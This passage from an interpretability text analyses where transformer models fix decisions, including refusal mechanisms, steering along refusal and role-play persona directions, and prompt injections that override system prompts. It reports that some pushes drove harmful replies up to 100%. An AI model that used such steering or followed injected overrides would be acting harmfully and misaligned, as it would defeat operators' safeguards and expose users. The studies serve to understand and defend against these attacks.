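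The study measures a choice by its margin,

$$M = z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of the letter the model wrote and the sum covers the other chapter letters. This is the logarithm of the odds in favour of that letter, in units called nats. The median margin for a chapter letter was 6.02 nats, or odds of about 410 to 1.

To find where the choice becomes fixed, Saha Roy took 746 code mentions and paired each with another mention in the same patient's reasoning for which the model chose a different chapter. At the token from which the model writes the letter, Saha Roy replaced the stream after a given layer with the stream from the paired mention. The swap had no effect before layer 16, but from layer 24 on it made the model prefer the paired mention's letter. The original letter's margin fell by a median of 9.1 nats at layer 24 and 16.7 nats at layer 28.

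The two falls would look almost the same on a probability curve. For an example that starts at the median margin, the original letter's probability among the chapter letters would drop to about 4% at layer 24 and about 0.002% at layer 28.

As with other whole-stream patches, only attention can cause the steps in this curve, so attention must bring most of the decisive information to this token somewhere between layers 16 and 28. The curve doesn't identify the heads responsible or show how much any block wrote towards the letter.

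Saha Roy tested the heads in two separate experiments. One was an ablation that replaced each head's output with its average over the text. The other copied the outputs of a set of heads into a run on a different patient's summary, where the model favoured another chapter, to see how much of the original choice came back. The ranking of heads subtracts each head's effect at places where the model is not choosing a code, because some heads affect letters everywhere.

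| Top-ranked heads, out of 1,600 | Share of margin removed by ablation | Share of choice restored by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

A value above 1 in the middle column means ablation reversed the choice. Random sets of the same size never scored above 0.09 on either test.

Many of these heads come after the point where the swap already transfers the decision. Of the top 40, 24 are in layers 24 to 31 and 14 are in layers 32 to 39. The highest-ranked head, L39H38, is in the last layer and mostly attends to the model's own reasoning. After a swap at layer 28, it can still read the original reasoning, yet the model chooses the other letter. The new stream may change where L39H38 attends, or other writes may outweigh it, and the swap result doesn't show which. Either way, the flat part of the curve doesn't mean that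 the remaining layers write nothing.

L28H21 and L26H36 attend to the lines of the code list that belong to the chosen chapter. When Saha Roy blocked their attention to those lines, L28H21 lost a median of 70% of its effect on the letter, and L26H36 lost a median of 33%. Blocking the same number of tokens from other chapters' lines had almost no effect.

These results don't show how much of the letter's lead the heads write and how much the MLP blocks write. Copying all 1,600 heads at this token restores the original margin completely, but only because the MLP blocks then receive their original inputs and so write their original outputs. If an MLP block wrote most of the lead, copying the heads that feed it would still restore that lead, and the heads would appear responsible.

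Direct logit attribution would be a poor substitute for these tests. When the model chose between two similar codes, the heads' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the effects of ablating them. Two important heads in the final layer had the correct rank, but L30H11, which attends back to the similar code mentioned earlier and acts mainly through later layers, had a score close to zero.

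The chapter can also be available several tokens before the model uses it. Saha Roy cut the reasoning short and added "So the code here is". For 36% of the chapter letters, the model already gave the letter it would later write, a median of seven tokens early. Ablating the 16 heads most involved in this early answer, at the tokens leading up to it, lowered its margin by a median of 4.46 nats. When the original reasoning then continued, the margin at the actual code fell by only 0.84 nats. The model largely works out the chapter again when it writes the code, so extracting an answer early is weak evidence that the model had already committed to it.

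A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, gave similar results with different heads. Its own top 40 heads restored 90% of the chapter choice. Both models come from the Qwen family, so this doesn't show that other families work the same way.

### Digits of an answer

A 2026 experiment on arithmetic in Qwen 2.5 7B shows that two running totals of the same decision can differ widely. The model writes its answer one digit at a time. In "7x24=168", it predicts the 1 at the equals sign, the 6 at the 1, and the 8 at the 6. The experimenter saved the residual stream at these positions for many problems and patched in states that belonged to a different answer. Each patch was either the state from a single problem with that answer, an average over all problems with that answer, or an average over all problems with a given digit in a given place.

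At layer 20, the patched-in answer almost never came out. Its probability rose over layers 22 to 24, with small differences between digits and types of patch, and by layer 24 every version had its full effect. The logit lens had barely begun to move by then, although the model has only 28 layers. (Layer 24 also matters in Olmo and Qwen3-14B, but this is a coincidence, as they have 32 and 40 layers.)

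The experiment was a response to work with a natural language autoencoder. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this as a pair of models, one that turns an internal state into text and one that rebuilds the state from the text alone. Another researcher had applied such a pair to layer 20 of the same model on multiplication problems. The explanations often contained a different problem with the right digit in the right place, such as "9*12 = 108" when the model was about to write the 1 of 168. Including the linear probe that this researcher trained afterwards, there are four measurements of roughly the same decision:

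| Measurement | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit appears in the text explanation | 90.5% | not measured |
| Digit is the linear probe's first guess | 50.8% | not given |
| Effect of patching in another answer | very small | full |
| Logit lens on the final digit | very low | has barely begun to rise |

The model may not have finished the calculation by layer 20, despite the 90.5%, because the part that writes the explanations starts out as a copy of the model and can carry the calculation further itself. When the model was about to write a wrong digit, the explanation gave the same wrong digit in 88 of 137 cases and the correct one in only one. The explanations therefore follow the model's own calculation closely, but a copy might also make the same mistakes itself. The probe has a similar weakness. It was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20, probably because it can guess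 likely digits from information about the two numbers being multiplied.

The patching result also explains why one test of the explanations failed. The researcher changed the digit in the explanation, rebuilt the state from the edited text and put it back at layer 20, but the model wrote the new digit only about 5% of the time. Even real states from other problems had little effect at layer 20, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the explanation was accurate.

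Neither the patching curve nor the logit lens identifies which component writes the answer. For the patches from single problems, the rise over layers 22 to 24 shows roughly when attention stops bringing in information about the original problem that could change the answer. For the averaged patches, even this timing is uncertain, because an MLP block's output for an average input can differ from the average of its outputs for the individual inputs. For example, a neuron that passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones outputs 0 for an input of −2 and 4 for an input of 4, so its average output is 2. For the average input, 1, it outputs 1. MLP blocks can therefore change the curve when the patch is an average.

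The logit lens may lag because later blocks have yet to write the digit, or because the stream already contains it in directions that the unembedding doesn't read. Projecting each attention and MLP write after layer 24 onto the difference between two digits would help distinguish these explanations. MLP blocks are plausible sources of the digit, since other work on three-digit results has found separate sets of MLP neurons for the hundreds, tens and units.

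The same order appears in addition. Yan, in *Addition in Four Movements*, applied linear probes and the logit lens to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes could read the digits of the sum almost perfectly in the deeper layers, but the logit lens did not reliably rank the correct next token first until near the output.

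## Refusing a harmful request: attention, MLPs and the accumulated direction

Chat models learn to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction of the residual stream largely controls whether a model refuses. To find it, they ran a model on harmful and harmless prompts, averaged the stream over each set at one layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other.

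Let $\delta$ stand for the average over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones. Because the stream is a sum, the refusal direction at layer $l$ is

$$r_l = \delta h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (\delta a_k + \delta m_k).$$

The refusal direction is a running total, and it includes any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) point out in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that finding the direction doesn't show which components write it.

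In a chat model, the last tokens before the reply usually belong to a fixed template, so they are the same for every prompt and $\delta h_0 = 0$. Only attention can then bring the first difference between a harmful prompt and a harmless one to these tokens. The architecture does not determine which blocks turn that difference into a refusal.

### A score for writing towards refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, using 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consists of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

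They chose a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals and a set $C$ typical of compliance, then applied the logit lens before and after every block. If $z_v(h)$ is the logit that the lens gives token $v$, the refusal evidence in a state $h$ is

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)} .$$

This is the logarithm of the refusal tokens' total probability divided by the compliance tokens' total probability, so it doesn't saturate the way a probability does. A block's writing score is the change in $E$ when the model adds the block's write. For the MLP block in layer $l$,

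$$W_l^{\text{MLP}} = E(h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l) - E(h_{l-1} + a_l).$$

Weng and colleagues averaged this score over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a block that promotes refusal words equally on every prompt scores zero. They measured instruction-tuned models at the position used to predict the first visible token of the answer, and base models at the last input token.

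The changes in $E$ over all blocks sum to $E(h_L) - E(h_0)$. When every prompt ends with the same token, $E(h_0)$ cancels between harmful and harmless prompts, so the attention and MLP totals add up exactly to the final gap in refusal evidence between the two groups.

But the logit lens can divide the credit between blocks differently from direct logit attribution, because it normalises each state separately. Suppose the last MLP block receives a stream with 5 units towards refusal at a scale of 1. The block adds 1 unit and also cancels a large part of the stream that is unrelated to refusal, which halves the scale. The reading goes from 5 to $6/0.5 = 12$, so the block scores 7. Direct logit attribution divides every contribution by the final scale, so it would give this block $1/0.5 = 2$ and the earlier ones a total of $5/0.5 = 10$.

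### MLP blocks write most of it

In all 18 instruction-tuned models, the MLP blocks wrote more net refusal evidence than the attention blocks. The MLP total was higher than in the matching base model in every pair, while the attention total was higher in only 12. Probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models. Post-training mainly changed what the models do with this information, and did not systematically improve how well probes could distinguish the prompts.

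Some of these contributions cancel out. For every unit that MLP blocks wrote towards refusal, they wrote 0.78 units against it in base models and 0.32 in instruction-tuned ones. The figures for attention were 1.66 and 1.20, so even after post-training, attention wrote more against refusal than towards it.

The MLP writing also shifted to later layers. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23% of the positive MLP writing in base models, about what an even spread would give, and 64% in instruction-tuned models.

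The choice of tokens could have produced these results, so Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with four different readouts. The first used their original token set, and the second used the token "I", which typically begins these models' refusals. The other two used the three and the eight tokens that best distinguished refusals from compliant replies in each model's own output. The MLP total was higher after post-training in all 12 combinations of model and readout, by 8.96 to 21.49. In 11 of the 12, the largest positive MLP score came from the final layer.

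The MLP total also exceeded the attention total in 11 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token lists:

| Readout for Qwen3-8B | Attention total | MLP total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token set | −1.94 | 16.73 | 14.79 |
| "I" | 0.47 | 15.39 | 15.86 |
| Three tokens per side | −0.52 | 15.40 | 14.88 |
| Eight tokens per side | 7.73 | 7.16 | 14.89 |

The last two rows have almost the same sum, but the MLP share falls by more than half between them. The final gap between harmful and harmless prompts is therefore much more reliable than its division between attention and MLP blocks. One possible explanation is that $E$ mostly follows whichever listed token has the highest logit. The eight-token list includes " illegal", which attention might raise partway through the network because the request is about something illegal. The score would include this rise as writing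 towards refusal. If later MLP blocks then raised "I", their measured contribution would be only the amount by which "I" overtook " illegal".

Weng and colleagues also checked whether MLP blocks in instruction-tuned models write more strongly towards all tokens. They compared positive writing towards the refusal tokens with positive writing towards 16 matched sets of control tokens. The ratio rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 in instruction-tuned ones, so the increase is specific to refusal. But this doesn't rule out the rescaling effect, because rescaling enlarges whichever gaps are already largest.

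### How much the final layer depends on the prompt format

In the main comparison, only the instruction-tuned models get a chat template, so their inputs differ from those of the base models. For six pairs, Weng and colleagues therefore gave both models the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:", and measured at the final colon.

| Pair | MLP total, base | MLP total, tuned | Last-quarter share, base | Last-quarter share, tuned |
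|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.11 | 6.17 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.89 | 14.65 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.66 | 1.06 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.67 | 4.68 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.99 | 5.58 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.72 | 7.83 | 20% | 15% |

The MLP total rose in all six pairs, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. The share from the last quarter of the layers rose in only two pairs. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the largest MLP score was now about 58% of the way through the network, but it had been in the final layer for at least three of the four readouts when the model used its chat template. There is therefore good evidence that post-training strengthens MLP writing towards refusal, but the layer that contributes most depends on the prompt format.

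Weng and colleagues also measured when the MLP blocks write towards refusal, using six Qwen models that can reason in text before answering. The blocks wrote little towards refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the start of the answer, their total jumped to a median of 16.76. With reasoning turned off, it was 13.94 at the same point, so the jump doesn't require reasoning text. But the score only measures whether the next token looks like a refusal, so it would miss any decision to refuse that the model had made during its reasoning before it was about to write "I cannot".

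### Testing the route from attention to MLP

Weng and colleagues tested whether the MLP blocks respond to what attention brings in, which the scores alone can't show. They paired harmful prompts with matched harmless ones and swapped individual writes between the two runs.

Copying one attention block's write from the harmful run into the harmless run generally raised the final refusal evidence, mostly for blocks in the middle and later layers. It barely changed what the MLP block in the same layer wrote. If attention acts through MLP blocks, it must therefore act through those in later layers. Copying an MLP block's write raised both the final evidence and that block's own score, especially late in the network.

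A second experiment tested that route directly:

1. Run the model on the harmless prompt and save all its MLP writes.
2. Run it again, but copy in the attention writes from the harmful prompt at a chosen range of layers. Call the resulting change in refusal evidence $T$.
3. Repeat step 2 while holding a chosen set of later MLP blocks to the writes saved in step 1. Call the part of $T$ that disappears $B$.

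$B$ would be zero if attention wrote the refusal directly, because holding the MLP blocks fixed would then change nothing, and it would equal $T$ if attention acted entirely through those blocks. Without reasoning, $B/T$ was 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B.

Fixing any later blocks might weaken the effect, so Weng and colleagues ran two controls on the first three models. The first fixed later attention blocks instead of MLP blocks, at the same layers and on prompts that had not been used to choose those layers. Averaged over swaps in both directions, fixing the MLP blocks removed 26.5% of the effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma. Fixing the attention blocks removed 19.2% in Gemma and increased the effect in the other two. Llama's 26.5% is much lower than its earlier figure, perhaps because this test fixed only two of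 its MLP blocks instead of five.

The second control held randomly chosen later MLP blocks fixed. This removed 49% of the added refusal evidence in Llama, 30% in Qwen3-8B and 73% in Gemma. Holding the selected layers fixed removed more in every model, but only slightly more in Gemma. The results therefore support a route through the later MLP blocks in general more strongly than a route through a particular few.

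The models' replies changed in line with the scores. Of 100 harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 11 normally, 39 after the attention swap, and 14 when the later MLP blocks were also held fixed. For Gemma-4-12B, the numbers were 14, 58 and 16. With reasoning turned on, the attention swap hardly changed how often either model refused, so there was little effect to attribute to the MLP blocks.

### Estimating the direction from one write

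Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, asked which activations give a direction that can make a model refuse more reliably. They estimated one direction from the accumulated stream and another from a single block's write before the model adds it to the stream, each time subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They added a multiple of the direction while the model was generating its reply, but only if a separate detector had flagged the prompt as harmful.

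When the directions were estimated from attention writes, the defence worked well against prompts that tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The share of replies rated harmful by an automated judge fell from 98% to 14% in Mistral-7B and from 25% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the replies remained coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires would do equally well, so the result is more useful as evidence about the direction than as a new defence.

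Researchers usually add a direction at the same write they estimated it from, so the first comparison couldn't separate the effect of the direction's source from the effect of where it was added. The two places also differ in scale. In Mistral, the residual stream is about 28 times as long as the attention write, so a push of a given length is relatively much weaker in the stream. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran a control with pushes of the same absolute length. They included Falcon-Mamba-7B, which isn't a transformer. It carries information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention but, like a transformer, adds each block's output to a residual stream.

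| Direction estimated from | Added to | Harmful replies, Falcon-Mamba | Harmful replies, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single write | Single write | 6% | 15% |
| Single write | Stream | 6% | 23% |
| Stream | Stream | 100% | 48% |

The push made Falcon-Mamba's text break down into repetition, which the judge still counted as compliance. The 100% therefore doesn't show that the model gave a useful harmful answer to every prompt.

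For a fixed direction, where the push is applied should matter little because the stream is a sum. If $h$ is the stream, $a$ is a block's write and $v$ is the added vector, then $h + (a + v) = (h + a) + v$. In Falcon-Mamba, each block makes only one write, so adding $v$ to the write is the same as adding it to the stream just afterward. In Mistral, a push on the attention write also changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, while a push on the stream after the whole layer does not. The difference between 15% and 23% is not statistically significant, but with 100 prompts per condition, this doesn't establish that the two places are equivalent. At other strengths, the two places in Mistral sometimes gave different results, and neither was always higher.

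### Why a direction taken from the total is harder to use

The formula for $r_l$ may explain why it matters more where a direction is estimated than where it is applied. A direction estimated from the attention write in layer $l$ contains only $\delta a_l$, whereas one estimated from the stream contains the differences from every earlier block. Pushing along the stream direction increases all of those differences, including some that may have little to do with refusing.

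Bosco and Srinivasan found a clear example in attacks that ask the model to play a character. They estimated a persona direction by comparing harmful prompts with and without the role-play text, then measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity was 0.74 in Mistral's residual stream but −0.11 in its attention output. The figures for Llama were 0.52 and 0.08.

Shared contributions from earlier layers could produce this difference. Suppose the two directions each have a part of length 1, orthogonal to everything else, and earlier layers have added the same vector of length 1.7 to both. Their cosine in the stream is then $1.7^2/(1 + 1.7^2) = 0.74$. If a layer then writes only the two separate parts, the cosine between those new writes is 0.

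The overlap between the persona and refusal directions makes it hard to change one without the other. On a stronger role-play attack against Mistral, their cosine in the stream was 0.76, so taking the persona direction out of a push towards refusal would remove $0.76^2$, or 58%, of the push. At the attention write, where the cosine was −0.02, it would remove almost nothing. Amplifying refusal alone at the attention write reduced harmful replies from 97% to 77%, and suppressing the persona alone reduced them to 96%. Doing both reduced them to 5%. With the same combination in the stream, 100% of replies were harmful.

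However, directions estimated from the stream can work when the push is much weaker. Bosco and Srinivasan also pushed Llama's stream by only 5% of its length. Harmful replies fell from 27.5% to 7.5% with the stream direction, but only to 20% with the attention direction, and the text stayed coherent in both cases. At twice that strength, the stream direction began to make the text incoherent. Each test used only 40 prompts, but the results count against the general claim that a usable direction has to come from a single write. The main advantage of a single-write direction seems to be that it works over a wider range of strengths.

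### Do the two studies conflict?

One study attributes the writing of refusal to late MLP blocks, while the other gets a good refusal direction from attention. These findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The writing score measures how far a block moves the stream towards refusal words. A direction estimated from a block's write shows how that write differs between harmful and harmless prompts, but gives little evidence of how much of the refusal the block wrote.

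The success of the attention-derived direction doesn't show that attention writes the refusal, either. Every later MLP block receives a changed input after the push and can write refusal in response, as Weng and colleagues' attention swaps suggest. Attention is also not the only usable source, since Bosco and Srinivasan estimated a direction from MLP writes too. In Mistral, the MLP direction reduced harmful replies from 100% to 0% with coherent text, while the attention direction reached only 85% in the same kind of test. Both directions worked well in Llama.

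To test directly whether attention acts mainly through the later MLPs, one could add the attention-derived direction to Llama-3.1-8B while holding those MLPs' writes at their original values. If it does, most of the added refusal should disappear. If the refusal remains, the direction must work some other way, for example by pointing towards refusal words itself.

### Evidence from smaller sets of components

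Siu and colleagues searched four models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Mini and Mistral-Small-3.2) for the blocks that build the refusal direction. They first measured how much refusal changed when they intervened on the accumulated stream, then looked for a smaller set of blocks where the same kind of intervention had a similar effect. Intervening on 28% to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer reproduced 88% to 101% of the original effect.

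Siu and colleagues found that attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, while some MLP blocks wrote against it. This need not conflict with the seemingly opposite finding of Weng and colleagues, because Siu and colleagues measured progress towards a direction that already exists partway through the network and included only the blocks before that point. They could not have detected a final-layer MLP block that turns this direction into the word "I". Their results fit a sequence in which attention gathers evidence that a request is harmful and later MLP blocks turn that evidence into the words of a refusal.

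A block's importance also differed from the size of its contribution. By my count, 32 of the 45 blocks in the four selected sets are MLP blocks, even though attention supplied more of the signal. The selected sets are not unique, since the search removed blocks one at a time and breaking ties differently gave somewhat different results. In Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2, the blocks left out of the set still had some influence over refusal, so these models seem to write part of the signal more than once.

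Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, worked with individual attention heads and MLP neurons in six models. They identified three groups:

- **Detection heads** attend more strongly from the last token to a harmful word, such as "bomb", than to a harmless word in its place, such as "model".
- **Safety neurons** are MLP neurons whose writes point along the refusal direction while the model generates a refusal.
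- **Refusal heads** are attention heads whose writes point along the same direction.

Ablations suggested that the refusal heads depend on both other groups, and more on the neurons than on the detection heads.

This account ends with attention heads instead of MLP blocks, but the two studies took measurements at different points. Chu and colleagues averaged writes over the whole reply, while Weng and colleagues measured just before its first token. Once a reply has begun with "I can't", attention heads can attend to those words and continue the refusal. Attention writes also cancel each other to a large extent, so individual heads could still push strongly toward refusal.

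The method may select some components that don't distinguish refusals from helpful replies. It projects a component's average write during refusals onto the refusal direction but doesn't subtract its write during helpful replies. A neuron that writes the same vector in both cases would score highly if that vector pointed in the refusal direction. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing harmful and harmless prompts in the score itself.

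### Strengthening refusal

Chu and colleagues tested the three groups by scaling up their output weights, which makes each component write more strongly without further training. Each group helped on its own, and scaling all three together helped most. Under an attack that appends an optimised string of text to the prompt, the average share of safe replies rose from 43.2% to 69.7%. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by 1.7%. This supports the idea that the selected components can influence refusal, but amplifying a component can have this effect even if it normally contributes little. Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show whether the model refused more harmless requests.

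Weng and colleagues used their measurements to decide when a model needs a reminder. Their method, Sentinel, combines a score for how clearly attention writes reveal harm with the MLP writing score. Before the reply begins, a classifier uses the underlying measurements to choose whether to add a reminder about safety, one about helpfulness, both or neither. They tested it on eight models, using attacks that had previously succeeded and harmless requests that the models had previously refused:

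| Method | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests still refused |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Sentinel | 35.2% | 55.7% |

The starting rates are high because the test deliberately uses past failures. Sentinel caused refusals on only 0.13% of ordinary harmless requests. Averaged over all three kinds of request, its error rate was 30.3%, compared with 38.1% using only the attention measurements and 35.0% using only the MLP ones. Attention and MLP writes therefore carry partly different information about what the model will do. In some successful attacks, attention writes still showed clear signs of harm, but the MLP blocks wrote little towards refusal. A monitor that measured only signs of harm would not have detected that the model was about to comply.

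## Choosing which instruction or document to follow

Chat models often receive instructions from both a system prompt, which an application's operator writes to set the model's role, and a user's message. In a prompt injection, the message or a document contains text meant to override the system prompt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the layers that determine whether a model follows that text. Patching the running total had a strong effect in their main model, but they found no single block that accounts for the effect.

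### Whole-stream patches and single writes

That model was Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The system prompt restricted it to customer service for a fictional company, and the test messages were attempts to make it abandon that role. Wen and colleagues averaged the last prompt token's residual stream over runs in which the model kept to its role. One layer at a time, they copied this average into runs in which the model had abandoned the role, and let the model write a reply. The flip rate is the share of these replies that kept to the role.

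The flip rate stayed low through layer 18, turned sharply upwards at layer 19 and peaked at layer 24. At seven layers, Wen and colleagues also replaced only the attention write or only the MLP write with its average from the resistant runs:

| Layer | Whole stream | Attention write only | MLP write only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
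| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 84 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 1.2 percentage points. The paper names the MLP as the main site at layer 16, where the gap between the attention and MLP writes is three prompts.

The effect at layer 24 is specific to resistance. On some prompts, the model kept to its role in some sampled replies but not in others. For these prompts, the average from runs that resisted raised the rate of keeping to the role from 57% to 93%, while an average from runs that gave in left it at 54%.

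The high flip rates after layer 24 are harder to interpret. Layer 36 is the final layer, and no later layer reads its output, so a patch there can change only the first token of the reply. The 88.1% flip rate at layer 36 therefore suggests that the first token largely determines how the reply continues. But general disruption can also stop a model from following an injection. On two public collections of injections, random vectors of matching size flipped exactly as many replies at layer 36 as the resistant averages did (60.9% and 56.8%). At layer 24, the resistant averages flipped 69.6% and 65.9%, while random vectors flipped 13.0% and 31.8%.

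### Did compliance build up progressively?

Wen and colleagues conclude that layer 24 doesn't compute the decision. They say the signal arrives in the incoming stream, "built up progressively" by the preceding blocks. The table supports the claim that most of the signal comes from before layer 24, but it doesn't show that the signal built up progressively.

The stream after layer 24 is the embedding plus 48 writes. A whole-stream patch replaces all of them at that token, while a sublayer patch replaces only one write. The whole-stream patch will therefore have the larger effect whenever earlier blocks wrote the decision, whether one block wrote it or many did. In an extreme case, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patched the entire state of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, at every position and recovered about 100% of the effect at every layer. The result has to be the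 same at every layer because all later computation depends only on the patched state.

A sharp rise in the flip rate also doesn't show whether one layer or many wrote the decision, because a reply flips only when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose a model gives in when the last token's total is zero or higher, and consider two versions of it. In the first, the attention blocks in layers 13 to 24 each write +1 on prompts where the model gives in and −1 in the average resistant run. In the second, one attention block in layer 19 writes +12 or −12, and no other block affects the total. Assume that a patch doesn't change what later blocks write.

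| Patch | Twelve equal writers | One writer in layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stream after layer 18 | No flip | No flip |
| Whole stream after layer 19 | Flip | Flip |
| Attention write in layer 24 | No flip | No flip |
| Attention write in layer 19 | No flip | Flip |
| Attention writes in layers 13–24, except 19 | Flip | No flip |

With twelve equal writers, patching the whole stream after layer 18 gives a total of −6 + 6 = 0, and patching it after layer 19 gives −7 + 5 = −2. The outcome changes at a single layer even though all the writers contribute equally. Only the last two rows distinguish the versions.

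Wen and colleagues report no patch like those in the last two rows. The whole-stream flip rate rises by 75 points between layers 16 and 24. Sixteen blocks write in that interval, but the sublayer table covers only the two in layer 24. Determining whether one block or many write the decision would require attention-only and MLP-only patches at each layer from 17 to 23. Patching all the attention writes or all the MLP writes in that range together, leaving out one block at a time, would show whether any block is indispensable. The paper also doesn't report a joint patch of layer 24's two writes.

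The other sweeps point to a fairly narrow range of layers. When the injection came after an ordinary first exchange, the flip rate was 11.3% at layer 16, 66.1% at layer 20 and 87.1% at layer 24, with 72% of the rise occurring by layer 20. With more varied public prompts, it was 3.3% at layer 18, 8.9% at layers 20 and 22, and 12.2% at layer 24. These results suggest that attention brings much of the decisive information to the last token around layers 19 and 20. Several components could still be writing the decision, and the 21.4% for each of layer 24's blocks suggests that layer 24 contributes too, although the sublayer table has no random control to confirm this.

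An unbounded measurement would help and would need no further interventions. Like the refusal direction, the average difference between resistant and compliant runs at layer 24 is the sum of the differences in the individual writes. Projecting each term onto the total difference would show how much each block contributed to it. If the difference builds up progressively, many layers should have similar terms. The projection wouldn't show how strongly each term affects the reply, but one could restrict it to the eight directions out of 2,560 that Wen and colleagues found carried most of the patch's effect, with a flip rate of 81.0%.

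*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied the layer-by-layer test to a different decision. Patching the whole stream identified a window of important layers, and patching each layer's attention write narrowed this to four main writers, in layers 21, 24, 26 and 30, with layer 24 the strongest. The attention writes did not explain a late suppression effect in the whole-stream curve, so the paper proposes MLP patching to find the source of this effect.

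Even if one attention write in layer 19 had the full effect, the head could be copying a decision the model had already made at an earlier token. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) raises this question about a Llama model that calculates with days of the week. Whole-stream patching shows that the answer is present at the last token from about layer 18, but not whether the model computed it there or copied it.

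The effect of patching the last prompt token also depends on the setting. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in text before replying, the highest flip rate was only 21%. When Mistral-7B acted as an agent and read injected text in tool outputs, patching a single token did no better than a random vector. The model's choice there may depend on many generated tokens. If so, there is even less reason to expect a single component to write the decision.

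### System prompt against user, head by head

When a system prompt and a user give conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that a linear readout of the model's residual stream predicts which one it will follow. Steering along the average of directions that were each fitted to a different conflict raised the rate of following the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Directions chosen mainly for how well they separated the pooled examples gave no comparable control. The steering result covers one model and four conflicts, all about matters such as format and word choice.

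*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* starts from the writes instead. For each head, it adds up the source-token terms over the system's instruction and, separately, over the user's. The readout direction is the unembedding vector of the first token the model was about to write. For example, if the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French, that token might be "Je".

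Adding these scores over all heads shows which instruction contributes more overall. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that this total is closely related to whether models violate the hierarchy, and credits the comparison to an earlier paper, *Who is In Charge?* (2025). The newer paper's method, V-Steer, changes every head where the user's instruction outscores the system's by more than a small margin. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors at the system instruction's tokens by 3.5 and those at the user instruction's tokens by 0.25. Because a head's write is a weighted sum of value vectors, this directly scales the two contributions.

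The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on simple conflicts:

| Heads changed | System instruction followed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Heads selected by direct score | 83.5% |
| All heads | 83.9% |
| A random half | 58.6% |
| Only the heads not selected | 5.4% |
| Heads selected by gradient | 83.8% |

Changing the unselected heads failed, which is good evidence that the scores pick out relevant ones. Changing every head worked slightly better but caused repetitive output 14 times as often, though still only 0.29% of the time. The gradient method includes effects that pass through later blocks, so its similar result suggests that direct scores missed little that mattered for choosing heads in this task.

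The random half scored 58.6%, which is more likely to reflect several heads with overlapping effects than a single decisive head. If a single head were decisive, one fixed random half would score near 84% when it included that head and near 7% when it didn't, and drawing a new half for each prompt would average about 45%. The measured score fits neither case well, and the three other versions of the test gave 59% to 69%.

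This doesn't show how much each head contributes in the unmodified model, because multiplying a value vector by 3.5 can give a minor head a large effect. The scores also leave out the MLP blocks. The readout uses one token's logit instead of a logit difference, so a head can score highly without affecting the choice between the two instructions. The paper leaves the question of whether the selected heads form a stable circuit for later work.

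Adding a sentence telling the model that it must always follow the constraint hardly changed the pattern of scores, and nearly the same heads favoured the user. In the corresponding test on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of following the system instruction rose only from 6.6% to 10.8%.

### Neurons that write towards one document

A model can face the same kind of choice between two documents. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one might date Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the disagreement.

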